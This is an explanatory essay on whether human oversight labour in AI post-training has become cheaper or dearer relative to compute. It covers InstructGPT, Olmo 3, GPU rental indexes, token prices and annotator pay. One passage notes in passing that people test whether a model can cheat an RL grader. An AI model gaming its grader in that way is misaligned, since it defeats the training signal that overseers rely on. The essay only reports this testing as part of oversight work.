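# The price of human oversight relative to compute in AI training

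## What do developers buy when they pay for human oversight and for compute?

A company that builds a large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, pays for both oversight labour and compute. Oversight labour is the paid work of comparing the model's answers, writing down what a good answer must contain, reviewing outputs and looking for failures. Compute is the computing power that trains and runs models. Developers often pay for it by the GPU-hour, which is one hour's use of one of the specialised chips on which AI runs. Compute can partly replace oversight labour, because a developer can have a model do some of the judging instead of a person. How much human judgement goes into an AI system may therefore depend on what it costs relative to having a model do the judging.

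### From raw text to a finished assistant

Training begins with pretraining. The developer has a network predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across an enormous body of text. The developer adjusts the network's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to improve its predictions. Nobody grades answers at this stage. The resulting model continues text fluently but does not reliably do what a user asks.

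The later stages, together called post-training, turn that model into an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the developer trains it on demonstrations, which are prompts paired with good replies. A preference label records which of two or more answers a judge prefers, and training on these labels then shifts the model towards the preferred kind of answer. In reinforcement learning on graded tasks, the model attempts a problem many times, a grader scores each attempt, and training strengthens whatever led to high scores. Developers vary the order and the mix, and the largest disclose little about either. Anthropic (2026) reports only that its autumn 2026 models went through pretraining followed by "substantial post-training".

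| Stage | What people may be paid to do | What machines do |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Collect and clean text | Learn from trillions of tokens |
| Demonstrations | Write model replies | Write replies in people's place; learn from them |
| Preferences | Compare or rank answers | Generate the answers, often judge them, learn from the labels |
| Graded tasks | Write tasks and grading criteria, check the graders | Attempt each task many times, score the attempts, learn from the scores |

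### InstructGPT and its 40 contractors

People were central to the post-training of OpenAI's InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) hired about 40 contractors through the freelance marketplace Upwork and the data vendor Scale AI. Data vendors recruit people to produce training data, tasks or judgements and sell the results to AI developers. Candidates first had to flag sensitive text, rank answers and write replies to delicate prompts. The researchers looked for roughly 75% agreement between the candidates' choices and their own.

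The contractors who passed wrote demonstrations, which went into a set of about 13,000 prompts for fine-tuning GPT-3, OpenAI's pretrained model. They also ranked between four and nine answers from best to worst for each of about 33,000 other prompts. A ranking of K answers contains K(K−1)/2 pairwise comparisons, so each ranking produced between 6 and 36. Comparisons from the same ranking overlap heavily, so 36 of them are worth less than 36 separate judgements. When the researchers shuffled all the comparisons into one dataset, the model trained on them overfitted, meaning that it fitted its training examples at the expense of new ones. They had to keep each prompt's comparisons together. The meaning of a price per preference label therefore depends on whether the label is a separate judgement or one of several comparisons from a single ranking.

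What learned from these rankings was a reward model, a separate language model that takes a prompt and an answer and outputs one number, r. OpenAI used one with 6 billion parameters, far smaller than the 175 billion of the largest model in the project, partly to save compute. Training sets the scores so that the gap between two answers predicts the labeller's choice:

P(labeller prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

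Equal scores mean that a labeller is equally likely to choose either answer, and a two-point lead for answer A means that a labeller would choose it about 88% of the time. In the reinforcement learning stage, the language model answered prompts from a set of about 31,000 with no human labels, and the reward model scored the answers in place of the contractors. OpenAI had paid for a fixed amount of human judgement, and used compute to apply it to as many answers as the run required.

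Ouyang and colleagues used 4.9 petaflop/s-days for the supervised fine-tuning of their largest model and 60 for its reinforcement learning, together less than 2% of the 3,640 used to pretrain GPT-3. (One petaflop/s-day is a thousand trillion operations a second for a day.) Labellers preferred the resulting model's answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time. Yet even in 2022, price limited how much human oversight OpenAI bought. Contractors agreed with one another only about 73% of the time, which is a reason to have several of them judge each comparison, but most comparisons went to a single contractor "for cost reasons".

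### Judging by machine

A reward model still learns from human labels. AI feedback removes people from the labelling too: a model produces the judgements or scores, and the developer trains on those in place of human ones. Olmo 3, an unusually well-documented family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, relied on it heavily. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) breaks its preference data into parts. For 125,000 pairs the developers took one answer from a large model and one from a much smaller model and simply counted the large model's answer as the better one. A GPT model judged another 125,000 pairs, and a further 10,000 came from synthetic conversations of several turns. None of these recipes needs a person to compare two answers. (Olmo 3 also had no reward model at this stage. It used direct preference optimisation, or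 DPO, which adjusts the language model on the pairs themselves.)

Other developers still pay for human preferences. In its system card for Claude Opus 5, the safety and capability report released with the model in July 2026, Anthropic says it engages workers through data work platforms for "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing".

Who or what grades an answer depends on whether a program can check it. In mathematics and coding a program often can, by matching the answer to a known solution or running a test, and developers call training on these checks reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Elsewhere, according to *JudgmentBench* (2026), preferences and rubrics are the two dominant forms of supervision. A rubric is a written list of weighted criteria that a person or a model uses to grade an answer. For example, a rubric for a medical answer might give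 weight 3 to naming the right drug and weight 1 to warning of side effects, so an answer with the right drug and no warning scores three quarters. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) treats the automatically checkable answer as a special case of a rubric, in which correctness is the only criterion and has a weight of one.

Rubrics split oversight into defining the standard, which experts may do once, and applying it, which a model can then do thousands of times. An experiment in *Autorubric* (2026) used 402 prompts, each with about seven expert-curated yes-or-no criteria, and had a Gemini model score a language model's answers during training. The judging cost about $12 for 50 training steps. On 81 held-out prompts, the number of answers that met every criterion rose from 21 to 30, though 30 is the best result from ten checkpoints and so is biased upward. The $12 also excludes the cost of the experts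 who wrote and curated the criteria. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) points out that, with a model as judge, the training signal depends strongly on how good the judge is.

The tasks are the other large human contribution to this stage. Barber and Denain, who gathered accounts from 18 people at start-ups and AI labs for the research group Epoch AI, define an RL task as a prompt plus a grader. The task often sits inside a simulated environment, such as a copy of a spreadsheet program or a travel site. People design the tasks, check that they are solvable and test whether a model can cheat the grader. A task commonly sells for hundreds or thousands of dollars.

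### What the compute bill contains

Olmo 3 is also the best public source on how developers use compute. In *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*, Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026) count 8.34 million GPU-hours across its development. The final training runs, which produced the released models, used 1.49 million of those. The other 82% went to experiments, failed runs and comparisons between settings, and that share exceeded 91% in every post-training stage.

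Much of the compute in post-training now goes to producing answers. For the 32-billion-parameter "Think" version, which reasons at length before it replies, 87% of the energy specific to its post-training went to generating attempts at tasks, which averaged more than 10,000 tokens each. The chips that did the learning were idle about three quarters of the time, waiting for these attempts. On top of the 8.34 million hours, the developers used about 4.9 million hours on a different type of chip to generate synthetic training data and filter prompts. Developers were thus paying for compute to get some of what OpenAI had bought from contractors in 2022.

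Multiplying these hours by a rental price gives their cost in dollars. *Olmo 3* (2025) puts the cost of training the 32-billion-parameter model at $2.75 million, at $2 per hour on an Nvidia H100 chip. At the same rate, the 8.34 million hours for the whole model family would cost about $16.7 million. A comparison with human spending can therefore change severalfold depending on whether it counts only final runs or all R&D compute (everything used to develop models, but not to serve customers).

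### Oversight and material to imitate

Human work in post-training counts here as oversight labour only if it judges the model's behaviour or defines what good behaviour is. A contractor who reads two of the model's sonnets and picks the better one is doing oversight, and so is one who writes a rubric. Writing a sonnet for the model to copy does not count, because it supplies material to imitate. Some work is harder to classify. When a reviewer corrects a model's answer, the correction is oversight, but the corrected text is also a demonstration. InstructGPT's contractors wrote their demonstrations under detailed instructions about helpfulness, and one could argue that this work also defined good behaviour.

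The distinction matters because a developer could double its spending on "human data" without buying any more judgements. But it is hard to see in the accounts, partly because the same people do both kinds of work. For *WebGPT* (2021), a project that trained a model to answer questions using a web browser, 56 contractors from Upwork and the vendor Surge AI supplied both demonstrations and comparisons. They were paid by the hour, not by the task, so the natural unit on the invoice was an hour of a contractor's time, regardless of which kind of work they did.

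Vendors also bundle the products. Innodata, a listed data vendor, sells fine-tuning datasets, human preference work and safety testing, and it reports training data, model evaluation, alignment and safety as a single segment in its accounts. Even one product can serve both purposes. A developer can use an RL task to score attempts, or save the successful attempts and train another model to imitate them. When Barber and Denain asked a founder how customers divided their use between the two, the founder said the question was "pretty hard to answer".

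Disclosures by developers are no more detailed. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists preference data as a type of text in the training corpus, alongside software code, prose and mathematical data, and has no separate entry for paid human judgement. A vendor's revenue from AI developers will usually overstate what those developers paid it for oversight, and it excludes oversight by the developers' own staff. In 2022, researchers at OpenAI wrote the labelling instructions and settled edge cases in a shared chat room, and that work would appear under salaries, if anywhere.

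### Three ways to compare the prices

The simplest comparison divides the price of an hour of human work by the price of a GPU-hour. If a labeller costs $30 an hour and a chip $2, this hourly ratio is 15. The ratio is easy to observe, but what an hour buys varies for both labour and compute. A new chip does more arithmetic in an hour than an old one, and Morrison and colleagues warn that hours on the two types of chip used for Olmo 3 are not directly comparable in computing capability. An hour of a physician's work also differs from an hour of a casual worker's. The full price of labour includes recruitment, training, checking and the vendor's margin as well as the wage. *Building a Precise Video Language with Human-AI Oversight* (2026) reports that training annotators was the project's largest single cost, larger than the cost of annotation itself. A newcomer typically needed one and a half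 to three months of paid training to reach 90% accuracy.

A judgement ratio divides the price of a human judgement by the price of an AI judgement on the same material. It is closer to the choice a developer faces than a ratio of hourly prices, because human and AI judgements can replace each other in a way that an hour of labour and an hour on a chip cannot. The prices need to be adjusted for quality. If a judgement costs $1 and is right 80% of the time, a correct judgement costs $1.25. But when labellers often disagree, as InstructGPT's did by agreeing only 73% of the time, it is not obvious who decides what "right" means, so the adjusted price is uncertain too.

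The spending ratio divides everything a developer spends on oversight labour by everything it spends on compute. Strictly speaking it is not a price at all. It equals the hourly ratio multiplied by the ratio of the quantities bought:

spending ratio = (price of an hour of work / price of a GPU-hour) × (hours of work / GPU-hours)

The two factors can move in opposite directions. Suppose that an invented developer faces these figures in two different years:

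| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Price of an hour of oversight labour | $20 | $40 |
| Price of a GPU-hour | $4 | $2 |
| Hourly ratio | 5 | 20 |
| Hours of oversight labour bought | 100,000 | 150,000 |
| GPU-hours bought | 5 million | 100 million |
| Spending on oversight labour | $2 million | $6 million |
| Spending on compute | $20 million | $200 million |
| Spending ratio | 10% | 3% |

Human work has become four times as expensive relative to compute, while its spending ratio has fallen by more than two thirds, from 10% to 3%. The developer buys 50% more hours of human work than before and pays three times as much for them, but it has expanded its use of compute much faster. The fall in the ratio therefore does not show that human judgement became cheap or that the developer bought less of it.

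## How has the price of compute moved?

Since 2023 the price of arithmetic on AI chips has fallen by about a third a year. The price of a given level of model ability has also fallen, on most estimates much faster. The hourly rent of Nvidia's H100 more than halved between late 2023 and mid-2025, but the price of one-year contracts rose almost 40% between October 2025 and March 2026. Meanwhile, the cost of a leading model's final training run has at least doubled each year. An operation, a GPU-hour, a token and a training run are different purchases, so whether human judgement has become expensive relative to compute depends on which price is used in the comparison.

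### What a dollar of chips buys

Epoch AI tracks the price of compute by dividing the total peak performance of the AI chips sold each quarter by what buyers spent on them. From the start of 2023 to the end of 2025, performance per dollar grew by 49% a year after inflation, with a 90% confidence interval of 36% to 66%. This means the price of each operation fell by about 33% a year (1/1.49 ≈ 0.67). Performance per dollar grew by only 6% a year until mid-2024, while most of the money was going to Nvidia's H100, and then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's next generation of chips, Blackwell.

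Launch prices of Nvidia's top datacentre GPUs rose by 22.7% a year from 2007 to 2025, according to *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026). But performance rose faster. By Epoch's figures, the GB300, a Blackwell chip, costs about 5.5 times as much as the P100 did in 2016 and does roughly 200 times the work.

How fast the price falls also depends on numerical precision. Chips work faster with shorter, less exact numbers, such as 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones. Epoch weights each operation by its number of bits, so doing twice as many operations on numbers half as long doesn't improve a chip's result on this measure. *To Store or To Regenerate?* (2026), which also uses Epoch's hardware data, finds that the price of 16-bit arithmetic falls by 30% a year, or by about 41% a year when newer low-precision formats are included. A developer whose judge model works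 well at low precision therefore benefits from the faster decline.

These figures use the speed on the manufacturer's specification sheet and include only the price of the card. They leave out the cost of servers, networking, electricity and idle time, which was considerable for Olmo 3.

### The rent of an H100

Chip rents move much more than purchase prices because they depend on how many people want the chips that month. Epoch estimates that buyers paid about $30,000 for an H100 in 2023 and $26,000 in 2025, a fall of 13%. Rents fell by more than half over roughly the same period.

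H100 rental prices started at about $4.70 an hour and then rose above $8 as start-ups rushed to train models, according to Latent Space's *$2 H100s*. At $4.70, an owner could recover the cost of the chip in under a year and a half, so investors financed many more of them. By 2025, GPU rental companies had spare chips and were competing for customers.

The research firm SemiAnalysis publishes two series that show the fall. It also sells pricing data and helps AI labs find GPUs to rent, so it has a commercial interest in this market. The composite, described in *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*, blends prices from cloud companies, marketplaces and a survey of contracts. The contract column below gives the middle half of the survey's prices for a one-year commitment.

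| Period | Composite index, per hour | One-year contract, per hour |
|---|---:|---:|
| Second half of 2023 | $6.62 | $2.65–3.30 |
| Second quarter of 2024 | $4.77 | $2.20–2.50 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | $3.91 | $1.90–2.10 |
| July 2025 | $2.79 | $1.70–2.00 |
| October 2025 | $2.84 | $1.45–1.95 |
| January 2026 | $2.82 | $1.50–2.05 |
| March 2026 | $2.80 | $2.00–2.70 |

The price of a one-year H100 contract rose from $1.70 in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, although most observers had expected it to keep falling as the more efficient next-generation Blackwell chips arrived. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* attributes the rise mainly to demand from image and video generation and from AI agents, which use large numbers of tokens to work through long, multi-step tasks. Supply also tightened. Memory prices rose several times over, server makers raised their own prices by more than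 that increase justified, and some operators delayed new datacentres as a result. By spring, customers had booked all the capacity due to come online before August or September 2026, and some were renewing H100 contracts at the rates they had agreed two or three years earlier.

### Why the indexes disagree

Over those same five months, SemiAnalysis' own composite went from $2.84 to $2.80, so it did not reflect the shortage. This is largely because companies that sell GPU time on demand, meaning by the hour and without a commitment, set a fixed price and rarely change it. In a shortage, the chips run out before the price moves, and SemiAnalysis lists on-demand H100s as sold out from February 2026. The composite also gives extra weight to the largest cloud companies. Contract prices, which buyers and sellers negotiate privately, respond sooner, and SemiAnalysis argues that posted prices often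 adjust only after the contract market has shifted. I would trust the contract series more for this episode.

Advertised prices for compute can be higher than the prices renters actually pay. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that in mid-October 2026 the hourly price of an H100 was $2.74 for completed rentals, while the provisional median for advertised ones was $3.53, or 29% higher. The $2.74 figure covers only neoclouds, the smaller companies that specialise in renting out GPUs, and gives more weight to larger rentals. The $3.53 figure is based on 36 listings from 34 providers.

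Around 21 November, the page for Silicon Data's *LLM Token Expenditure Index (SDLLMTK)* showed the latest readings, $3.10 for the H100 and $6.94 for the B200, a Blackwell chip. The H100 reading is 13% above the October transaction price of $2.74, but this is not evidence of a 13% rise in a month, because Silicon Data's H100 index covers the largest cloud companies as well as neoclouds. In about April, SemiAnalysis's indexes were at $2.82 for the H100 and $3.68 for the B200. Silicon Data's readings are 10% higher for the H100 and 89% higher for the B200. The firms' methods could account for some of these differences, but the B200's rent has probably risen much more than the H100's.

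None of these indexes gives the average price paid by the largest AI developers, which mostly sign contracts of four or five years for tens of thousands of chips at a time. Market rents still affect them when they need more chips, and SemiAnalysis reports that they have been adding capacity through shorter contracts. Market rents affect smaller developers directly. At $3.10 an hour instead of $2, the compute behind the Olmo 3 family would cost nearly $26 million instead of $16.7 million.

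### Tokens at a fixed level of ability

Developers who use a model to judge answers often pay by the token, and token prices are hard to interpret without knowing which models they apply to. The median posted price fell from about $30 per million tokens in early 2023 to under $0.50 in early 2026, according to *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026), but the models on sale changed completely over that period. Silicon Data's token index weights prices by use, so it moves when customers switch models even if no price changes. The index fell from $0.80 to $0.65 per million tokens in six days in November 2026.

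Holding ability fixed takes more work. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, collected 21,024 posted prices and used 4,605 benchmark scores to estimate each model's capability, θ. The index comes from a regression:

log(price) = α + β × θ + δ_t

Here β is the premium for more capable models, and δ_t is the effect of month t. A change in δ from one month to the next is the change in price at constant capability. If a new model costs the same as last year's but is much better, δ falls, because a given level of capability has become cheaper even though neither model's price has changed.

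From January 2025 to July 2026 this quality-adjusted price fell by about 40% a year, with a 95% interval of 10% to 59%. When Zhu followed each model's own price, the fall was only 7% a year. The 40% estimate is sensitive to the benchmarks used for θ. Six of them showed signs that test questions had leaked into training data. Removing those six left the ranking of models almost unchanged but cut the estimated fall to 29% a year, with an interval that includes no fall.

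Other researchers measure the lowest price of reaching a fixed benchmark score and find much faster declines. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates a five- to tenfold fall each year, and Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) gives very roughly the same range. In September 2026 Epoch AI published a figure of thirteenfold.

| Estimate | What stays fixed | Fall in price per year |
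|---|---|---:|
| Zhu, same models | The model | 7% |
| Zhu, quality-adjusted | Estimated capability, across all models on sale | 40% |
| *The Price of Progress* | Benchmark performance | 80–90% |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Ability to complete a task, at the lowest cost | 92% |

Part of the gap comes from comparing the whole market with its cheapest models. That cannot explain all of it, because Zhu also tracked the cheapest capable models and found that their price per token fell by only 37% to 57% a year, depending on how capable they had to be. The periods also differ, as the thirteenfold estimate starts in 2023. And the faster estimates measure the cost of completing a task, which also falls when a model needs fewer tokens. Zhu could not establish any fall in the price per completed task, but had data for only 14 of the 87 models on Epoch's cost frontier, so this is a weak test of Epoch's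 result. Epoch also notes that small models trained to imitate larger ones do disproportionately well on benchmarks, which would make ability look cheaper in the faster estimates than it is.

A developer that always wants the best available judge benefits much less from any of this. *The Price of Progress* points out that much of the recent progress on benchmarks has required more expensive models.

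### How a dearer hour can buy cheaper answers

The link between rents and the price of ability is a short calculation:

cost of a task = (rent per GPU-hour / tokens per GPU-hour) × tokens per task

Rent is only one of the three terms. Better chips and software for running models raise the number of tokens per hour. At Silicon Data's November rents, a B200 costs 2.2 times as much per hour as an H100, so its tokens are cheaper if it produces more than 2.2 times as many per hour. According to a November 2026 analysis listed in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while its computing capacity grew 2.6-fold, so each unit of computing capacity can now do about 1.8 times as much agent work.

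The number of tokens per task can also fall. To score about 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens in April 2025, while GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million in December. Epoch puts the drop in cost at roughly threefold. Since the number of tokens fell more than eightfold, each token must have cost nearly three times as much.

Algorithmic progress is the part of these gains that comes from better methods rather than better or cheaper chips. *The Price of Progress* estimates that it makes a given level of performance about three times cheaper to run each year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote that algorithmic progress has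 been the largest contributor to the recent growth in capabilities. Even the threefold estimate more than offsets the rise in H100 contract prices. If rent rises by 38% and a task needs a third of the compute, the task costs 46% of what it did.

Rents may still have slowed the decline. Zhu's quality-adjusted price fell in 2025, then stayed roughly flat from January to July 2026, as the shortage took hold. The interval for the change over those months runs from a 17% fall to a 32% rise, so the timing is weak evidence at most.

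Whether human oversight has become cheaper or more expensive relative to compute can depend on which of the two prices is used. If a labeller's pay had stayed the same from October 2025 to March 2026, an hour of their time would have become cheaper relative to an hour on a rented H100. Over a longer period, the same labeller would have become much more expensive relative to a model of fixed ability.

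### The cost of a whole training run

The cost of a final training run is the price of compute multiplied by the quantity used, and that quantity has grown enormously. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) estimated this cost for 45 leading models in *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?* They charged each run for the share of the hardware's value that it used up, plus energy, and found that the cost grew 2.4-fold a year from 2016 (95% interval 2.0 to 3.1). When they multiplied chip-hours by cloud rents instead, growth was similar at 2.6-fold a year, but the costs were about twice as high on average. Cloud rents include the cloud company's margin, which many developers don't pay because they own their chips.

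The growth estimate has since gone up. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), in its November update, estimates that training costs are rising 3.5-fold a year and the compute used in training fivefold. These rates imply that the cost of each operation falls by 30% a year (3.5/5 = 0.7). This is close to the decline in chip prices, which is reassuring, though the figures may not cover exactly the same years.

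The cost of the most expensive single training run has grown more slowly. In *The price of the frontier*, Poleg charts Epoch's estimates up to July 2026 and finds a roughly tenfold increase since GPT-4 in 2023, or about a doubling each year. At 3.5-fold a year, the increase would have been more than sixtyfold. Epoch has cost estimates for only some models, so the chart may be missing the most expensive runs. The estimates it does include may be too high, since Kaplan wrote that outsiders have typically overestimated the compute used to train Claude models.

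Cottier and colleagues also worked out the full development cost of four models from 2023 or earlier: GPT-3, GPT-4, Google's Gemini Ultra and Meta's OPT-175B. This included experiments as well as the final training run. Hardware accounted for 47–67% of the total, energy for 2–6%, and research and development staff, including their equity, for 29–49%. The staff figure covers everyone who did research and development, so we can't tell from it how much went to people who judged the models' answers.

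## How has the pay for human judgement moved?

In the mid-2010s, a typical worker on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for money, earned about $2 an hour. In October 2026, recruiters advertised up to $400 an hour for civil rights attorneys to help train AI models. But the attorneys do very different work from the crowdworkers, and the few reports that track pay for similar work describe cuts. Most of the apparent rise seems to come from developers hiring more qualified people for harder tasks rather than paying more for the same judgement.

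### Two dollars an hour

*A Data-Driven Analysis of Workers' Earnings on Amazon Mechanical Turk* (Hara, Adams and colleagues, 2017) analysed logs from a browser plugin installed by 2,676 workers. The logs cover 3.8 million tasks between September 2014 and January 2017, when common jobs on the site included transcription, image tagging and classification. The median worker earned between $1.77 and $2.11 an hour, depending on how the researchers measured working time. Only about 4% earned more than the US federal minimum wage of $7.25.

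Unpaid time accounts for part of this. The median stretch of work paid $3.18 an hour when the researchers counted only the time a worker had a task open, and $1.77 when they also counted gaps of up to a minute between tasks.

The average requester (Mechanical Turk's term for a customer) paid $11.58 an hour. Workers typically earned much less, partly because lower-paying requesters posted many more tasks. An average that counts every buyer once can therefore be several times what a typical hour of work pays. Figures from job advertisements have the same problem today.

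Workers can also earn far less than the developer pays for their labour. *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour* (Perrigo, 2023) used payslips and contracts to compare the two amounts at Sama, an outsourcing firm. From November 2021, Sama's staff in Kenya labelled passages describing sexual abuse, hate speech and violence. OpenAI used the labels to train a detector for toxic text, which it later built into ChatGPT. The workers took home between $1.32 and $2 an hour, while OpenAI paid Sama $12.50, or six to nine times as much. Sama replied that workers could earn $1.46 to $3.74 after tax, which is still less than a third of the contract price, and that the $12.50 also covered infrastructure, benefits, quality checkers and team leaders.

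The price per label is less certain than the price per hour. Workers told Perrigo that Sama expected them to label 150 to 250 passages in a nine-hour shift, but Sama said the figure was 70. At $12.50 an hour, a passage cost OpenAI 45 to 75 cents by the workers' count and $1.61 by Sama's.

### Generalists and experts in 2025 and 2026

Many annotators in the United States earn more than these workers did, but still not much. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a Communications Workers of America report, draws on a survey of 160 US data workers by the union's Alphabet branch and the advocacy group TechEquity. Respondents reported a median wage of $15 an hour and a median week of 29 paid hours, or about $22,600 a year. A quarter relied on public assistance. Two-thirds spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and only 30% said they were paid for such time. Three unpaid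 hours a week would reduce the median worker's effective wage to $13.59 an hour, and eight to $11.76.

The union campaigns for these workers and its sample is small, but a much larger dataset also shows many people earning near this level. *Teaching AI to think* (Cunningham, 2026) presents figures from the payroll company Deel, which counted more than 70,000 AI trainers worldwide by the end of 2025. About 30% of them earned $15 to $20 an hour, 19% earned $50 to $75, and 6% earned $100 or more.

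Mercor's *AI Trainer Salary*, a guide from a data vendor that specialises in recruiting experts, puts average US pay at $31 an hour in early 2026. According to Business Insider's *An AI startup powering Meta and OpenAI cut thousands of workers*, Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody, said in September 2025 that the company's own average was $95 an hour, against about $30 at its rivals Scale AI and Surge AI. The $95 figure is hard to reconcile with Mercor's statement that autumn that it managed over 30,000 contractors and paid them more than $1.5 million a day. At $95 an hour, $1.5 million a day covers fewer than four hours a week per contractor. Either most of them worked very little, or the average gives the best-paid projects more weight than their share of the hours.

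Advertised rates are higher again. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), summarising a Bloomberg report, also lists $170 an hour for experts in condensed matter physics and up to $120 for software engineers. EconoTimes' *AI Training Listings Offer Civil Rights Attorneys Up to $400 an Hour* (2026) describes the attorneys' $400 as the top of the advertised range. The figure therefore does not show what any attorney earned or how many hours of work were available. xAI listed $45 to $100 an hour for its "AI tutors" in 2025, according to Entrepreneur's *Elon Musk's Startup xAI Is Laying Off 500 Employees* (2025).

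The broadest count of advertisements comes from AITraining.jobs, a job board that checks the vendors' listings every hour. On 5 December 2026, its *AI Training Jobs & Remote AI Trainer Jobs* (2026) gave a median of $50 an hour across 3,262 advertised rates. Its *AI Training Coding Jobs* (2026) gave a median of $60 for coding roles alone. These medians probably overstate pay for a typical hour of work, because a listing counts once whether the vendor wants one physicist or 5,000 raters.

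| When | Work | Hourly pay | Type of figure | Source |
|---|---|---:|---|---|
| 2014–17 | Small tasks on Mechanical Turk | $1.77–2.11 | Median worker's earnings | Hara and colleagues |
| 2014–17 | Same | $11.58 | Average across customers | Hara and colleagues |
| 2021–22 | Labelling toxic text in Kenya | $1.32–2.00 | Take-home pay | Perrigo |
| 2021–22 | Same | $12.50 | Price OpenAI paid | Perrigo |
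| 2025 | US data work | $15 | Median in a survey of workers | Communications Workers of America |
| September 2025 | xAI tutors | $45–100 | Advertised range | Entrepreneur |
| September 2025 | All work at Mercor | $95 | Average, according to its chief executive | Business Insider |
| November 2025 | Rating model outputs for Meta | $21, then $16 | Project rate | Business Insider |
| Early 2026 | All US AI trainers | $31 | Estimated average | Mercor |
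| October 2026 | Software engineers | $120 | Advertised maximum | PYMNTS |
| October 2026 | Civil rights attorneys | $400 | Advertised maximum | PYMNTS |
| December 2026 | All AI training roles | $50 | Median advertised rate | AITraining.jobs |

### Did the price rise, or did the work change?

Average pay can rise while every individual rate falls. Suppose that an invented vendor buys 90% of its hours from generalists, who need no professional qualification, at $20 and 10% from experts at $100. It pays $28 an hour on average. The next year it cuts the generalists' rate to $16 and the experts' to $90, but splits the hours equally between the two groups. Its average rises to $53. The change has two parts:

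change in average pay = Σ (old share × change in rate) + Σ (new rate × change in share)

The first sum is the effect of price, which lowered the vendor's average pay by $4.60. The second is the effect of the changed mix of workers, which raised it by $29.60. If the vendor had kept its original mix, its average pay would have fallen by 16%.

The mix of workers has clearly shifted from generalists toward specialists. Reuters' *xAI Lays Off Hundreds of Generalist AI Tutors* (2025) reports that xAI laid off at least 500 people from its data annotation team in September 2025 and said it would increase its team of specialist tutors tenfold, in fields such as medicine and finance. Scale AI cut a team of generalist contractors the following month. Decisions like these raise average pay even if no individual worker's pay rises. By October 2026, experts made up 30% of participants on the British data-work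 platform Prolific, according to PYMNTS.

The mix of work also affects comparisons within a single year. Among US trainers in Deel's data, men earn a median of $50 an hour and women $30. Cunningham attributes the gap to specialisation, noting that women hold 55% of the psychologist roles but only 26% of the mathematician roles.

Developers have not moved steadily from generalists to specialists, though. *xAI Freezes Specialist Hiring for Grok Chatbot Amid Regulatory Pressure* (Miller, 2026) reports that xAI paused hiring specialist tutors less than a year after the layoffs. Mercor was still recruiting generalists in November 2026. *Should an AI Hater Take Cash from an AI Firm?* (Horgan, 2026) quotes an invitation to join its "Generalist Expert" network, whose members write prompts and reference answers and grade model outputs. Horgan is a science journalist with several books and a long-running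 column. If people with that background now count as generalists, even a series that tracked only generalists' pay would reflect changes in who does the work as well as changes in price.

The clearest evidence on pay for the same work comes from a Mercor project called Musen. At its peak, more than 5,000 people worked on it for Meta, on tasks that included ranking the outputs of different models. In November 2025 Mercor ended Musen and offered its contractors a similar project, Nova, at $16 an hour instead of $21, a 24% cut. A contractor who worked on both told Business Insider that the tasks were the same. In its email to workers, Mercor presented the lower rate as a trade-off for steadier work and higher limits on weekly hours. A contractor would have had to work 31% more hours to earn as much as before. A Mercor spokesperson called the information "inaccurate" but declined to say which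 details were wrong.

Other Mercor workers describe something similar. Josh Dzieza interviewed more than 30 people in this industry for a feature in The Verge (summarised by Longreads and published in Chinese translation as 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己*, 2026). One of them, a former content marketer called Katya in the feature, first wrote grading criteria for chatbot answers. A later project paid $8 an hour less for almost the same work, and in the same amount of time Katya also had to find requests that the model would fail. Nearly all the interviewees said that projects demanded more, allowed less time and paid less as they went on.

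Hourly wages don't capture all of these cuts. Mercor at first gave one retail expert eight hours for each task, then five, then three and a half. Even at the same hourly rate, that lowers the pay per task by 56%.

Nearly all these accounts concern one vendor, and workers whose pay has fallen have more reason to talk to journalists than those who got a raise. The accounts show that rates for similar work can fall quickly, but not how far rates fell across the market.

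Mercor cut pay just as compute was becoming more expensive. In October 2025, when a one-year H100 contract cost $1.70 an hour, an hour of Musen work cost as much as about 12 GPU-hours. If Nova still paid $16 in March 2026, when the contract price had reached $2.35, an hour of the same work cost less than 7 GPU-hours. Human judgement of this kind would have become about 45% cheaper relative to compute in five months. This calculation uses the workers' pay, and Mercor and Meta have not disclosed whether Meta's bill also fell or Mercor kept the difference.

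### What sets the rate

The simplest explanation for the high rates in law and medicine is that vendors have to offer professionals something close to what they could earn elsewhere. In the four weeks to 4 December 2026, Surge AI advertised a median of $300 an hour for work in law, medicine and finance open to US residents, according to AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card*. The median for mathematics and science across all platforms was $90. But outside earnings do not explain every rate. In Conversations with Tyler's *Brendan Foody on Teaching AI and the Future of Knowledge Work*, Foody discusses why Mercor pays poets $150 an hour, presumably far more than most poets earn from poetry. A developer may find that worthwhile because a model can apply one poet's criteria to thousands of answers.

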